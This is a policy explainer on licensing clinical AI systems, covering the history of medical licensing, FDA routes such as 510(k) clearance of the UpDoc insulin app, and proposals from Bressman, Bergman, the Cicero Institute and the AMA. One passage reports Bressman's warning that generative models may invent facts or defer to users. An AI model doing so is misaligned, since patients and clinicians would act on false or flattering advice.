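# Licensing clinical AI systems: what the medical licence offers as a model, and where it fails

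## What does a medical licence do, and how is clinical software authorised now?

Licensing clinical AI is a proposal to authorise AI systems for diagnosis and treatment much as governments authorise doctors. A licence here is government permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. The holder gets it by proving competence, and it can be suspended or revoked. A clinical AI system is the whole deployed product that makes, or helps make, a diagnosis or treatment decision. It includes the model, its instructions, its data connections and its safeguards. Such products often run on a base model, which is a general AI model made by another company. Autonomous clinical AI is a system whose decision reaches the patient without a clinician first reviewing that case.

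In the United States, states license people to practise medicine, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the products those people use, including software. Utah has tested the boundary between these two systems by letting software from a firm called Doctronic renew some prescriptions. It did so under a regulatory sandbox, a temporary agreement that relaxes rules for a company in return for oversight and data. Whether the doctor's licence is a good model for such software depends on what each system does in practice.

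### Where the licence came from

For much of the nineteenth century, almost anyone in the United States could practise medicine. Most states had repealed their early licensing laws by mid-century, and graduates of serious medical schools competed with botanical healers, sellers of patent remedies and people whose diplomas had required little more than a fee. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), an essay by a physician who favours licensing AI, describes the licensing laws of the late nineteenth century as a response to a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners. The laws also shielded established physicians from some competition, and scholars still dispute how much they protected patients.

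The Supreme Court ruled in Dent v. West Virginia (1889) that states could require physicians to be licensed. West Virginia obliged every physician to hold a certificate from the state board of health. An applicant could qualify with a diploma from a reputable medical college, with ten years of practice in the state, or by passing the board's examination. Frank Dent had practised for about six years and held a diploma from a Cincinnati college that the board did not consider reputable. A court convicted him of practising without a certificate and fined him $50. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that a state may protect people from ignorance and incapacity as well as from fraud, so long as its requirements suit the occupation and can be met through reasonable study. The part of the opinion that applies most easily to software is Field's point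 that few patients can judge a doctor's learning for themselves, so they have to rely on the assurance that the licence gives.

A medical licence that relies on a diploma is only as reliable as the training behind that diploma. In 1910 Abraham Flexner, an educator working for the Carnegie Foundation, published a survey of all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. Many of them admitted students with little schooling and taught by lecture, without laboratories or access to hospital wards. The number of American schools fell from about 160 in 1904 to 85 in 1920, a decline that had begun before Flexner's visits, and the remaining schools adopted a common course of training. States grant the licences, but every state board relies on much the same requirements, which national bodies oversee. Bressman's lesson for AI is that a state licensing an AI system today would have no such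 bodies to rely on.

### From medical school to hospital privileges

The modern sequence starts with a degree from an accredited school. Candidates for the MD then sit the United States Medical Licensing Examination, a computer-based test in three parts that range from basic science to the management of patients. Until 2020 candidates also had to examine actors playing patients, but the organisers suspended that component in the pandemic and dropped it the next year, so no national examination for MDs now includes observation of a candidate with a patient.

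That work happens during residency, which is three to seven years of paid practice under senior doctors in a teaching hospital. New residents work with a supervisor in the room or nearby, and gain independence task by task as supervisors come to trust them. State boards typically grant a full licence after one to three years of residency, often before the resident finishes specialty training.

The state medical board, which licenses and disciplines physicians, checks an applicant's degree, exam scores, training and any disciplinary record. It then grants a licence to practise medicine and surgery that is not divided by specialty, so the licence itself allows a psychiatrist to remove an appendix.

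The hospital stops the psychiatrist through privileging, the process by which it decides which procedures a licensed clinician may perform there. A surgeon who wants to remove gallbladders, for example, requests that privilege and shows training and a record of recent cases. A committee of the medical staff reviews the request, and the hospital's governing body decides. Colleagues commonly watch or review the first cases after a privilege is granted, and the hospital reappraises its staff every few years. Specialty certification, which private boards award based on their own examinations, narrows practice further. It is legally voluntary, but many hospitals and insurers require it.

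Privileging works only where there is a hospital. A doctor in a private office can take up cosmetic procedures with few constraints beyond the threat of a malpractice suit and, in some states, rules on office surgery. An AI system that patients reach through a phone would be in the same position as that doctor.

Checks are lighter once a physician has a licence. Most states require continuing education at each renewal (California requires 50 hours every two years), which measures attendance more than skill. Boards act mainly on complaints and reports. They can reprimand a physician or restrict, suspend or revoke the licence, and the physician has a right to a hearing. Serious sanctions go into the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal registry that hospitals must consult before granting privileges, so that a doctor who loses a licence in one state cannot start again unnoticed in another.

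### Licences that the law itself narrows

The slogan "License it like a doctor" is therefore slightly misleading. Most proposals for AI would grant a permission that lists what the system may do, for whom, and with how much independence. Lawyers call this a scope of practice. The licences of nurse practitioners and physician assistants have one, but the physician's licence hardly does.

A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with graduate training who diagnoses, treats and prescribes. Many states license each nurse practitioner for a particular population, such as children, adults or psychiatric patients. More than half the states allow nurse practitioners to work without a physician's involvement, at least after some experience. The rest require an agreement with a physician or supervision by one. Physician assistants usually work under such an agreement, and in many states they may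 do only what the physician delegates, within that physician's field.

The statutes can be detailed. Texas lets both professions prescribe the most tightly controlled legal drugs, a class that includes many opioids, only in hospital and hospice care. California gives nurse practitioners independence in steps. After three years or 4,600 hours of supervised transition, they may work without a physician's standing instructions in clinics and groups where a physician also practises. After three more years, they may practise on their own. A legislature could use the same legal form to license software, limiting it by population, drug class and setting, and releasing it from supervision in stages.

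### The product route

The FDA's authority over a product depends on its intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the product is for and on whom it should be used. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a medical device, even without accompanying hardware. Regulators call this category "software as a medical device". Because the maker states the intended use, it in effect decides what the agency assesses.

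Most AI devices then take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. When FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* analysed the FDA's public list of AI devices in July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 entries, or 96%, had come through this route. The maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new kind of safety question. If a low- or moderate-risk product has no predicate, the maker can ask for De Novo classification, in which the FDA judges the device on its own evidence. Later products can then cite that device as their predicate. In 2018 the FDA used De Novo for IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and reports a result without a specialist reading them,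 so product authorisation has already allowed autonomy for at least one narrow task. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

The list has grown quickly since. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, counts 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, including 335 authorised in 2025. About three quarters are in radiology. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and describes it as incomplete.

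UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, is a good example of how clearance works. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician enters a treatment plan with a starting dose, a maximum dose, glucose targets and a rule for adjusting the dose. The patient logs glucose readings by voice or text, and the software computes the next dose from the clinician's rule. The predicate was an earlier insulin-dosing product, the d-Nav System. UpDoc had the same intended use, users and settings, and differed mainly in the brands and types of insulin it supported. The maker submitted usability studies and software testing. The summary's entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". The FDA cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025, 85 days after its submission on 29 September, according to the agency's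 *510(k) Premarket Notification* record.

UpDoc did not spend three years treating patients under supervision, as a resident does, and a calculator that follows a doctor's rule perhaps did not need to. But AI devices in general have a thin clinical record. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device authorised up to early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, illness or readmission. Such a search misses unpublished studies that makers gave to the FDA in confidence, but even a generous allowance for those would leave most of the devices without public evidence that patients do better.

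In principle, a significant change to software after release needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan allows some changes without one. The maker describes future modifications in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and the agency clears the plan together with the device. Under the FDA's clearance letter for UpDoc, a change consistent with the plan needs no new premarket notification. UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, including new insulin products, new languages, new ways of entering data and new dosing features such as sliding scales. Every change must leave the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. According to IntuitionLabs, about 10% of AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

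A physician who learns a new technique or changes their mind about a drug needs nobody's permission, because the licence attaches to the person and still covers them as their practice changes. A clearance, by contrast, covers one version of the software and a limited range of changes to it.

### Decision support outside the device rules

A good deal of clinical software never goes through any of this. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, works through the four criteria, all of which a software function must meet:

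1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, whether about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

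Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion. Autonomous clinical AI fails the fourth because no professional reviews its output.

There is a continuing dispute over how strictly to read the criteria. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, objected to a 2022 version of the guidance that counted software as a device if clinicians might defer to it too readily or had to act on it quickly. Gottlieb (2025) argued in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that Congress had meant to exempt tools that inform clinicians without deciding for them, however sophisticated the analysis, and that companies were leaving useful features out of electronic records to avoid regulation.

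The FDA relaxed its guidance somewhat in January 2026. It dropped time-critical use as a reason for failing the third criterion, as the National Law Review reports, and softened its position on software that offers one recommendation instead of a list. The result is a bit confusing, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes. Software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output still fails the third criterion, but where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the rules. The agency can withdraw that policy, and the guidance binds neither the FDA nor anyone else.

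### Products for Washington, practice for the states

Both systems follow a constitutional tradition in which states regulate the professions, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Dent, and Congress regulates goods in interstate commerce. The federal device statute therefore forbids the FDA to interfere when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. A maker may promote its device only for the intended use, but a doctor may use it for something else and is answerable to the state board and the courts for doing so.

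The division works because a licensed person stands between the product and the patient. Without that person, it is no longer obvious which government is in charge. According to Bressman, Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is the practice of medicine and so a matter for the state, but Bressman reads the FDA's own guidance as making the same software a device. When Bressman's essay appeared in April 2026, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot. A bill then before Congress would have let AI systems prescribe with state approval, which suggests that their power to do so under current law is at best unsettled. Even with federal clearance, organisations deploying clinical AI still have to deal with state practice-of-medicine rules, according to McGuireWoods, a law firm writing about UpDoc.

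### Why a general language model fits neither

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, observe that the FDA has used the device framework mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, and that generative models are hard to fit into it because they produce new text or images and can work across many domains. For example, a doctor might paste a patient's history into a chatbot and ask for possible diagnoses with reasons. A tool made for that purpose could meet all four Cures Act criteria. If the doctor then uploads a photograph of the patient's rash, analysing it is a device function, because the FDA counts any image analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image. If the patient types the doctor's original question into the same software, that use doesn't meet the criteria either, because no professional is involved. Yet if the maker offers the chatbot as a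 general assistant with no medical purpose, it may not be a device in any of the three cases. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's purview, as MedTech Dive notes, although many people ask them health questions.

Testing is also difficult. For ordinary software, reviewers look at tests on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA concedes that the range of both may be too large with generative AI for such testing to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is considering a competency-based assessment inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials, which would bring its regulation of products somewhat closer to licensing.

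The developer of a base model can update it without asking the company that built a medical product on top of it. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product and would let base-model developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models. The FDA asked for comments on how a device maker should detect and respond to a change in someone else's model.

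A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. But in June 2026 UpDoc had announced its product as the first cleared device to use large language models with patients. The FDA's summary of the clearance mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and it requires fixed rules for the insulin dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, accepts the company's description, with the language model handling the conversation and the rules handling the insulin. If that is right, the department's and UpDoc's statements can both be true on a strict reading, because a generative model may be talking to patients inside a cleared device without the FDA having authorised one to make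 the clinical decision.

The FDA has also given breakthrough designation, which brings priority in review but is not an authorisation, to several tools that draft radiology reports. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the most recent on 27 November. A separate pilot, called TEMPO, lets some companies collect data from real patients without premarket authorisation, including one whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most other firms are keeping to administrative and similar tools that do not trigger the device rules until the agency makes its demands clear. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the August paper drew hundreds of comments, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's *Considerations for the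 Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* expressly leaves aside whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The physician's licence, at least as it stands, fits a general model no better. Medical practice acts are written for a human applicant with a degree, a residency and a reputation to lose, so a state that wanted to license software would need a new statute or a waiver of the old one. The breadth of the licence is harder to transfer, because examiners test a doctor on only a sample of medicine and the state then permits all of it. The state assumes that someone who has passed, and has worked for years under supervision, will handle the untested parts sensibly and know when to call for help. Bressman warns that generative models may excel at test questions and still invent facts, defer to the user or behave unpredictably in real settings. Nobody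 has yet shown that a model that does well on a sample of medicine will handle the rest sensibly.

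## Who has proposed licensing clinical AI, and what would the licence cover?

Most proposals to license clinical AI borrow the examination, supervised start, regular checks and threat of revocation from the physician's licence, but would cover a narrower range of work. They differ on whether the software or the company that runs it should hold the licence. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, would authorise only particular functions.

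Licensing is one approach among many that legislators are considering. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislatures received more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. The bills include rules on bias audits, payment and patient consent, according to Penn LDI (2026), a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

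### Nurse practitioners as the first model

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022) set out the earliest detailed scheme in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*. They wanted a physician to monitor the software in use, and copied three ways of arranging this from state laws on nurse practitioners. Their concern was what happens after the FDA lets a product onto the market. The agency estimates that people report only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices, and the user of autonomous clinical AI is the patient, who is badly placed to tell a wrong dose from a right one.

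Under the scheme, the FDA would review each product as it does now and also assign it a level of oversight. At the independent level, the product could perform its authorised functions on its authorised patients without a physician. At the collaborative level, one or more physicians at the practice would write a protocol stating how they would check the product and which functions they had switched on. At the supervisory level, a physician would review every decision before it took effect. Morrell and colleagues give the example of software that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. A physician with a collaborative protocol might check every tenth prescription and every prescription for a child, while a supervising physician would have to check them all.

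The level would depend on the risk to the patient, the quality of the evidence, and how well the data behind the product represented its intended patients. Morrell and colleagues offer no formula for weighing these factors, but they suggest that a physician should always supervise software that treats critical conditions.

The proposal by Morrell and colleagues is not strictly a licence, because it adopts the practice rules for nurse practitioners but not the rules on training and licensing. A product would still need ordinary FDA authorisation. That authorisation would have no expiry date, though the agency would review the product again if an unplanned software change gave it a new intended use. If complaints arose, a regulator (probably the state medical board) could revoke the protocol and, if necessary, the physician's right to enter into another one. The penalty would apply to the doctor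 and the arrangement at one practice, so the product could stay in use everywhere else.

The scheme also relies on a comparison with nurse practitioners. A review of studies found that their independent practice widened access to care without lowering its quality. Morrell and colleagues expect similar benefits from independent software, but they present this as an assumption, and the nurses in those studies had graduate training.

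In 2024, David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel suggested in the journal *NEJM AI* that regulators might treat generative AI less as a device and more as a new kind of clinician, with training, testing, supervision and continuing checks on its work. Blumenthal is a former national coordinator for health information technology, and Patel previously led the FDA's work on digital health.

### Licensing the software

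Carmel Shachar, one of the nurse practitioner paper's three authors, then joined Eric Bressman, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra in writing the November 2025 *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that gave the idea its present form. Bressman and colleagues proposed an AI counterpart for each part of clinical licensing. The table below condenses their table, as reproduced by Penn LDI.

| Part of licensing | Human clinician | Generative AI |
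|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Accredited degree, board examinations, supervised training | Technical tests of predefined competencies, then a supervised pilot in accredited "implementation centers" |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patients and degree of autonomy | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with guidance on supervising each function |
| Local privileges | A health system approves specific procedures and can suspend privileges | A health system's AI committee grants privileges within the licence and can switch the model off |
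| Continuing oversight | Continuing education and periodic assessment | Yearly rerun of updated benchmarks, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | State boards can fine, suspend, revoke or order retraining, and report to a national data bank | Digital boards can impose probation, require patches or guardrails, suspend or revoke, and list disciplined models publicly |

Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a new federal digital licensing board license clinical AI. They also describe an alternative using existing bodies: the FDA would assess products before release, selected health systems would run the pilots, state medical boards would handle oversight and discipline, and a federal body would coordinate the boards' standards. This would spare developers 50 separate applications. But one agency would admit a product and 50 others could discipline it, so the coordinating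 body would need enough power to keep the boards consistent. Otherwise, Ohio could suspend a product while Indiana continued to allow it.

What the licence would cover is less clear than the procedure. In the original table, a digital board can put an "AI system" on probation, order "model patches" and keep a database of "disciplined models". The difference between a system and a model hardly matters when a product has a single maker. But according to the institute's summary, one company may build the foundation of a generative product, another may fine-tune it, and third parties may add plug-ins.

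Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a more definite case for licensing in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman started his argument from the shortage of doctors. AI that helps clinicians work faster can add only so much capacity, because every case still needs a clinician. Only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision can fill a gap of tens of thousands of physicians, and Bergman thinks those systems need a licence.

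The interview gives the example of an AI system in a federally funded rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The system would first pass the examinations that physicians take. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with human clinicians reviewing its cases until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. It would receive a licence only after that, for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It might handle routine cases itself, and would pass serious or unfamiliar ones to a person. The licence would need renewal every year or two.

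Under Bergman's proposal, Congress would have to create the licensing body, an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certification would bind the states. Medical educators, hospital accreditors and specialty boards would help set the benchmarks. States would still make rules on scope, supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage, but would be discouraged from certifying clinical competence themselves.

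The example shows how hard the plan would be to carry out. A clinic without physicians has nobody to review the cases during supervised deployment. The reviewers would have to work remotely, or the system would have to complete its trial at a better-staffed clinic, which would reveal less about how it performs in this one. If the licence covers a single setting, each of the more than a thousand federally funded health centres would need its own trial. The more likely compromise is a national certificate followed by local checks. Bergman wants every health system to validate a product on its own patients, because a good report from the vendor doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere.

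Bergman is clear, though, that the licence should apply at the level of deployment. Asked about a White House executive order on voluntary review of the most powerful AI models before release, Bergman objected that such review examines the model, whereas "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The same model might be harmless when it drafts appointment letters and dangerous when it adjusts insulin.

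The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would go further and treat the software itself as a prescriber. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that AI could qualify under federal law as a practitioner eligible to prescribe if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved it. The bill would remove a federal obstacle, but a state would still have to write the licence. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and a physician, has circulated a discussion draft of another proposal, the PATIENT AI Act, which is not yet a bill.

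### Licensing the company

The most fully drafted proposal, from the Cicero Institute, would license a business. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, set up the institute, a policy group that writes model bills for state legislators to introduce. The institute chose to license companies partly because a licensed provider could bill insurers. In the first version of the text, *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), it complained that without a licence AI companies could not get reimbursed, so they had to charge patients cash or sell their software to existing providers.

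The institute has since renamed and revised the bill, posting version 2.0 in August 2026 and version 2.1 on 25 September. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026), the August version, creates an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", defined as a corporate or legal entity. Every company that operates fully autonomous AI would need a licence, whatever condition the AI treats. Companies whose systems act under a clinician's supervision would usually need one too. Software that only provides information would be exempt, as would most software that advises clinicians or patients.

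Each licence would state a class and a level of autonomy. Class B is for products with FDA authorisation, whose makers would be automatically eligible. Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring for people who already have a diagnosis or have identified the condition themselves. Class A is the most contentious, because it covers diagnosis and treatment by systems that do not rely on FDA authorisation. The drafters call this a professional service rather than a device. However, a state cannot change the federal definition of a device, and the act authorises nothing that federal law expressly prohibits. A company could therefore hold a valid class A licence and still face FDA enforcement.

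An applicant would have to show malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, a plan for closing down safely and, if its system acts on patients, a physician as medical director. The head of the state's professional licensing division would then grant a provisional licence for two years. To get a full licence, the company would have to perform at least as well as human clinicians, and it could apply early if its results were clearly good enough. During the provisional period, the state could limit where the company operated, how many patients it took and which conditions it treated, and could require physicians to review a set number of cases. The limits on place and patient numbers would not apply to consenting patients with a physician's referral or attestation if they lived in an area short of clinicians, had a severe or life-threatening condition, or could not see a suitable clinician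 in reasonable time. Patients in much of rural America would meet at least one of these three criteria.

The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if an ethics board had to review the plans for collecting data. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence once its representative swore that it met the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. The physician Azra Bihorac describes this rule in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a critical commentary on version 2.1, but leaves out the August text's limit on the automatic licence, which lasts for 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first. That is much less than two years, but still long enough for a popular app to treat many people on the strength of a company's own statement about its safety.

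The act sets no fixed term for the full licence and leaves renewal to later rules. The company would report the system's performance every year, and the state could suspend the licence if results worsened. The state could also revoke the licence or impose fines or restrictions, all of which the company could challenge in court. A company with full authorisation in another state could usually skip the provisional period. The state could refuse if the other state's rules were materially less protective, if the company was in disciplinary trouble, or if it was asking for more autonomy than it already had. The first state to grant a full licence would therefore decide for many of the others, unless they judged its rules inadequate.

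The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network of state legislators and businesses, has also posted a nearly identical version of the text, titled the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It is a member's draft and would become official ALEC policy only if the legislators on the council's board approved it.

Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026), proposed by the chair of the House appropriations committee, already contained the three classes and the automatic licence. Under that bill, an 11-member board with clinicians, technologists, an ethicist and a member of the public would have granted and revoked licences. In the August model, a single official makes those decisions and a nine-member board mostly advises, though the board would have a say over new restrictions on AI providers.

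House lawmakers in Iowa advanced the bill in March over the objections of an independent physicians' group. The group's lobbyist, Dennis Tibben, argued that licensing boards already had rules that evolved with medicine, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, marked down the Idaho bill for creating a new board with its own staff, fees and enforcement powers. A House committee introduced that bill on 25 March, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50's *H0945* (2026) lists no action after 27 March.

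### Authorising a function

On 13 October 2026 the AMA published a governance framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Vaidya (2026) notes in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that industry groups have been issuing such guidance in the absence of federal regulation. The AMA says an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by continuing to perform well. In a footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes, the association defines "licensure" more narrowly, as authorisation for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

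This looks more like hospital privileging than a medical licence, because an AI system might have authority only to renew blood-pressure prescriptions. The definition doesn't name the body that would grant this authority. The AMA has separately called for FDA oversight of generative AI in devices, in proportion to risk.

By August 2026, two months before the framework, the AMA had a policy against licensing AI as a physician. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains the policy, and a press release distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. A resolution drafted for the AMA's annual meeting that year called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". It also sought legislation declaring that AI would not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing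 care.

Although their language differs, the AMA and the Cicero Institute would both limit a system's authority to the tasks for which it has evidence. They disagree mainly about the system's status. A licensed provider under the Cicero act could enter a provider–patient relationship and send a bill, while an authorised function under the AMA's proposal could do neither.

### The proposals on five points

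| Proposal | What is licensed | Who grants it | What earns it | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrell and colleagues | A product, usually with a physician's protocol | FDA | FDA device review | No fixed term; new review after some changes | A regulator revokes the protocol |
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI system or model | A federal digital board, or the FDA with state boards | Competency tests and a supervised pilot | No fixed term stated; yearly retesting | A board suspends or revokes it; a hospital can withdraw local privileges |
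| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | An AI system in a particular setting | A federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight | Physicians' examinations and supervised deployment | One or two years | Non-renewal, or action after monitoring |
| Cicero Institute | A company | A state licensing official | Insurance and other safeguards, then two years of performance data | Provisional for two years, then no fixed term | The official suspends or revokes it |
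| AMA | One function of an AI system | Not named in the definition | Evidence for that function | As long as performance supports it | Performance no longer supports it |

### What turns on the choice of licensee

Suppose company B sells a product that runs on company A's base model and adjusts the doses of blood-pressure drugs. Company B wrote the instructions and safeguards, and hospital C chose the patients and connected the product to its laboratory results. One week the product starts raising doses for people whose kidneys are failing. At first nobody knows whether company A updated its model, company B rewrote an instruction, or the hospital's laboratory began reporting a kidney test in different units.

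A licence on company A's model would put the duty on the only firm able to repair a fault inside the model. But company A has probably never seen the hospital's patients or company B's instructions, and it may not have built the model for medicine. Revoking the licence would shut down every medical product that used the model, including those that worked well, so a regulator would hesitate to revoke it. None of the proposals clearly adopts this option, though Bressman and colleagues come close with their model patches and their public list of disciplined models. Such a list would alert other companies building on the same model to a possible problem.

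Bergman's version would attach the licence to the product as it runs at hospital C. The regulator could suspend it there before anyone had found the cause, because the licence depends on how the whole arrangement performs. Other hospitals could keep using the product if their results stayed good. But company A can change the arrangement without asking anyone, and after an update the product at hospital C is not quite the one that passed the examination and the supervised trial. Company B would need a contract that froze the model or gave notice of changes. A regulator that licensed the product without reading that contract would not know how long its test results would stay valid.

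Under the Cicero act, company B would hold the licence. The state would then have a known business to question, fine or close, and the patient would know whom to complain to. Company B would have to answer for the product even if the fault lay in a model it could not inspect. The act requires it to keep a record of every version of its software for two years, so that auditors can replay a decision, but exempts components the company cannot access, such as general-purpose language models from other firms. If company A's update caused the wrong doses, the auditors might therefore be unable to replay the part that failed.

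A company can sell its software, but a doctor cannot transfer clinical judgement to someone else. If the state revoked company B's licence, another firm could buy the product and apply for its own licence. The act requires background checks on the applicant's large owners and senior officials, which would catch the same people returning under a new name but would miss the same software if new people ran the company. The act also doesn't say when a licensed company must requalify after changing its base model. It only limits the company to what its submitted specifications and validation support, and leaves the state to notice the change.

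Authorising a function, as the AMA proposes, would allow the most precise response. Whoever granted the authority could stop the product from raising doses but let it go on sending reminders and renewing stable prescriptions. Someone would still have to pay fines and investigate failures, so the rules would also need to assign duties to the two companies and the hospital. In a separate brief on liability, the AMA proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party controlled and knew.

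The choice matters even more if company B offered the same product directly to patients through a phone app, with no hospital involved. Nobody would then grant local privileges, compare the product's results with those of the clinic's own doctors, or switch it off when a nurse noticed something odd. Bressman and colleagues give those jobs to health systems, and Bergman also relies on the deploying institution. The Cicero act does not require a hospital, so it is the easiest of the proposals to apply to such an app, but company B would have to do most of the checking itself.

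## How could a licence limit what an AI system may do?

A licence could limit an AI system's task, patients, setting, actions, independence from clinicians and software version, as well as how long the permission lasts. A company selling a blood-pressure app directly to patients would need to know exactly what these limits were, and so would a state inspector checking whether the app had exceeded them.

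Utah's prescription-renewal pilot already has a written scope. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions already written by a licensed clinician for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a medicine or change a treatment plan. The permission lasts 12 months, can be extended once by up to a year, and covers none of Doctronic's other services. The drug list has 192 entries and no controlled substances, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company.

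A drug list alone is a loose limit. Utah's list includes propranolol for high blood pressure, migraine, anxiety and tremor, and a careful clinician would ask different questions about each before renewing it. Cadence (2026), a company that manages chronic disease for health systems, defines its patient group more narrowly. Its HypertensionOS software, which entered the FDA's TEMPO pilot in August, helps clinicians start and adjust medicines for adults with stage 2 hypertension, meaning readings of at least 140/90. The company excludes people who are pregnant or have heart failure, active cancer or kidney disease that requires dialysis. Patients who improve to stage 1 may stay on the software. Any scope needs a rule like that, because successful treatment moves people out of the group the regulator originally had in mind.

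*Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) recounts an example that Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, has used to explain why the setting matters too. In his example, patients may come to trust an agent that adjusts their blood pressure medicines on their own physician's recommendation, but the same agent may carry more risk when anyone can use it without a doctor.

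A 2026 workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption*, describes four levels of independence for software used in blood pressure treatment. At level 1 the software displays trends, and at level 2 it recommends a dose change that a clinician must approve. At level 3 it tells patients to change their dose according to an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. At level 4 it starts and adjusts prescriptions by itself. The institute called level 4 hypothetical in February 2026.

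The Cicero Institute's August act also sorts care by urgency into preventive care, chronic or non-critical conditions, and critical or time-sensitive conditions. The category depends on what was reasonably apparent at the time. If an app treats a headache as non-critical and the patient turns out to be having a stroke, the company has not broken its licence, provided it relied reasonably on the information available. People could still dispute whether the app asked the right questions.

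A licence can limit both which version of the software may be used and for how long. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and plans to feed clinical outcomes back into training, so the software may change during the 12 months. A stricter licence would name the versions of the base model, the instructions and the safety rules, and would lapse if the company changed any of them outside an agreed plan.

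### A licence for adjusting blood pressure medicines

Blood pressure is a good candidate for a first licence because clinicians already treat it by stepwise protocol. Suppose a state licenses a system to adjust the doses of medicines that a clinician has started. Patients measure their blood pressure at home and talk to the system through an app, and dose changes take effect without a clinician reviewing them first. The limits below are based on real protocols and trials where possible. The other numbers are illustrative, and a licensing panel would debate most of them.

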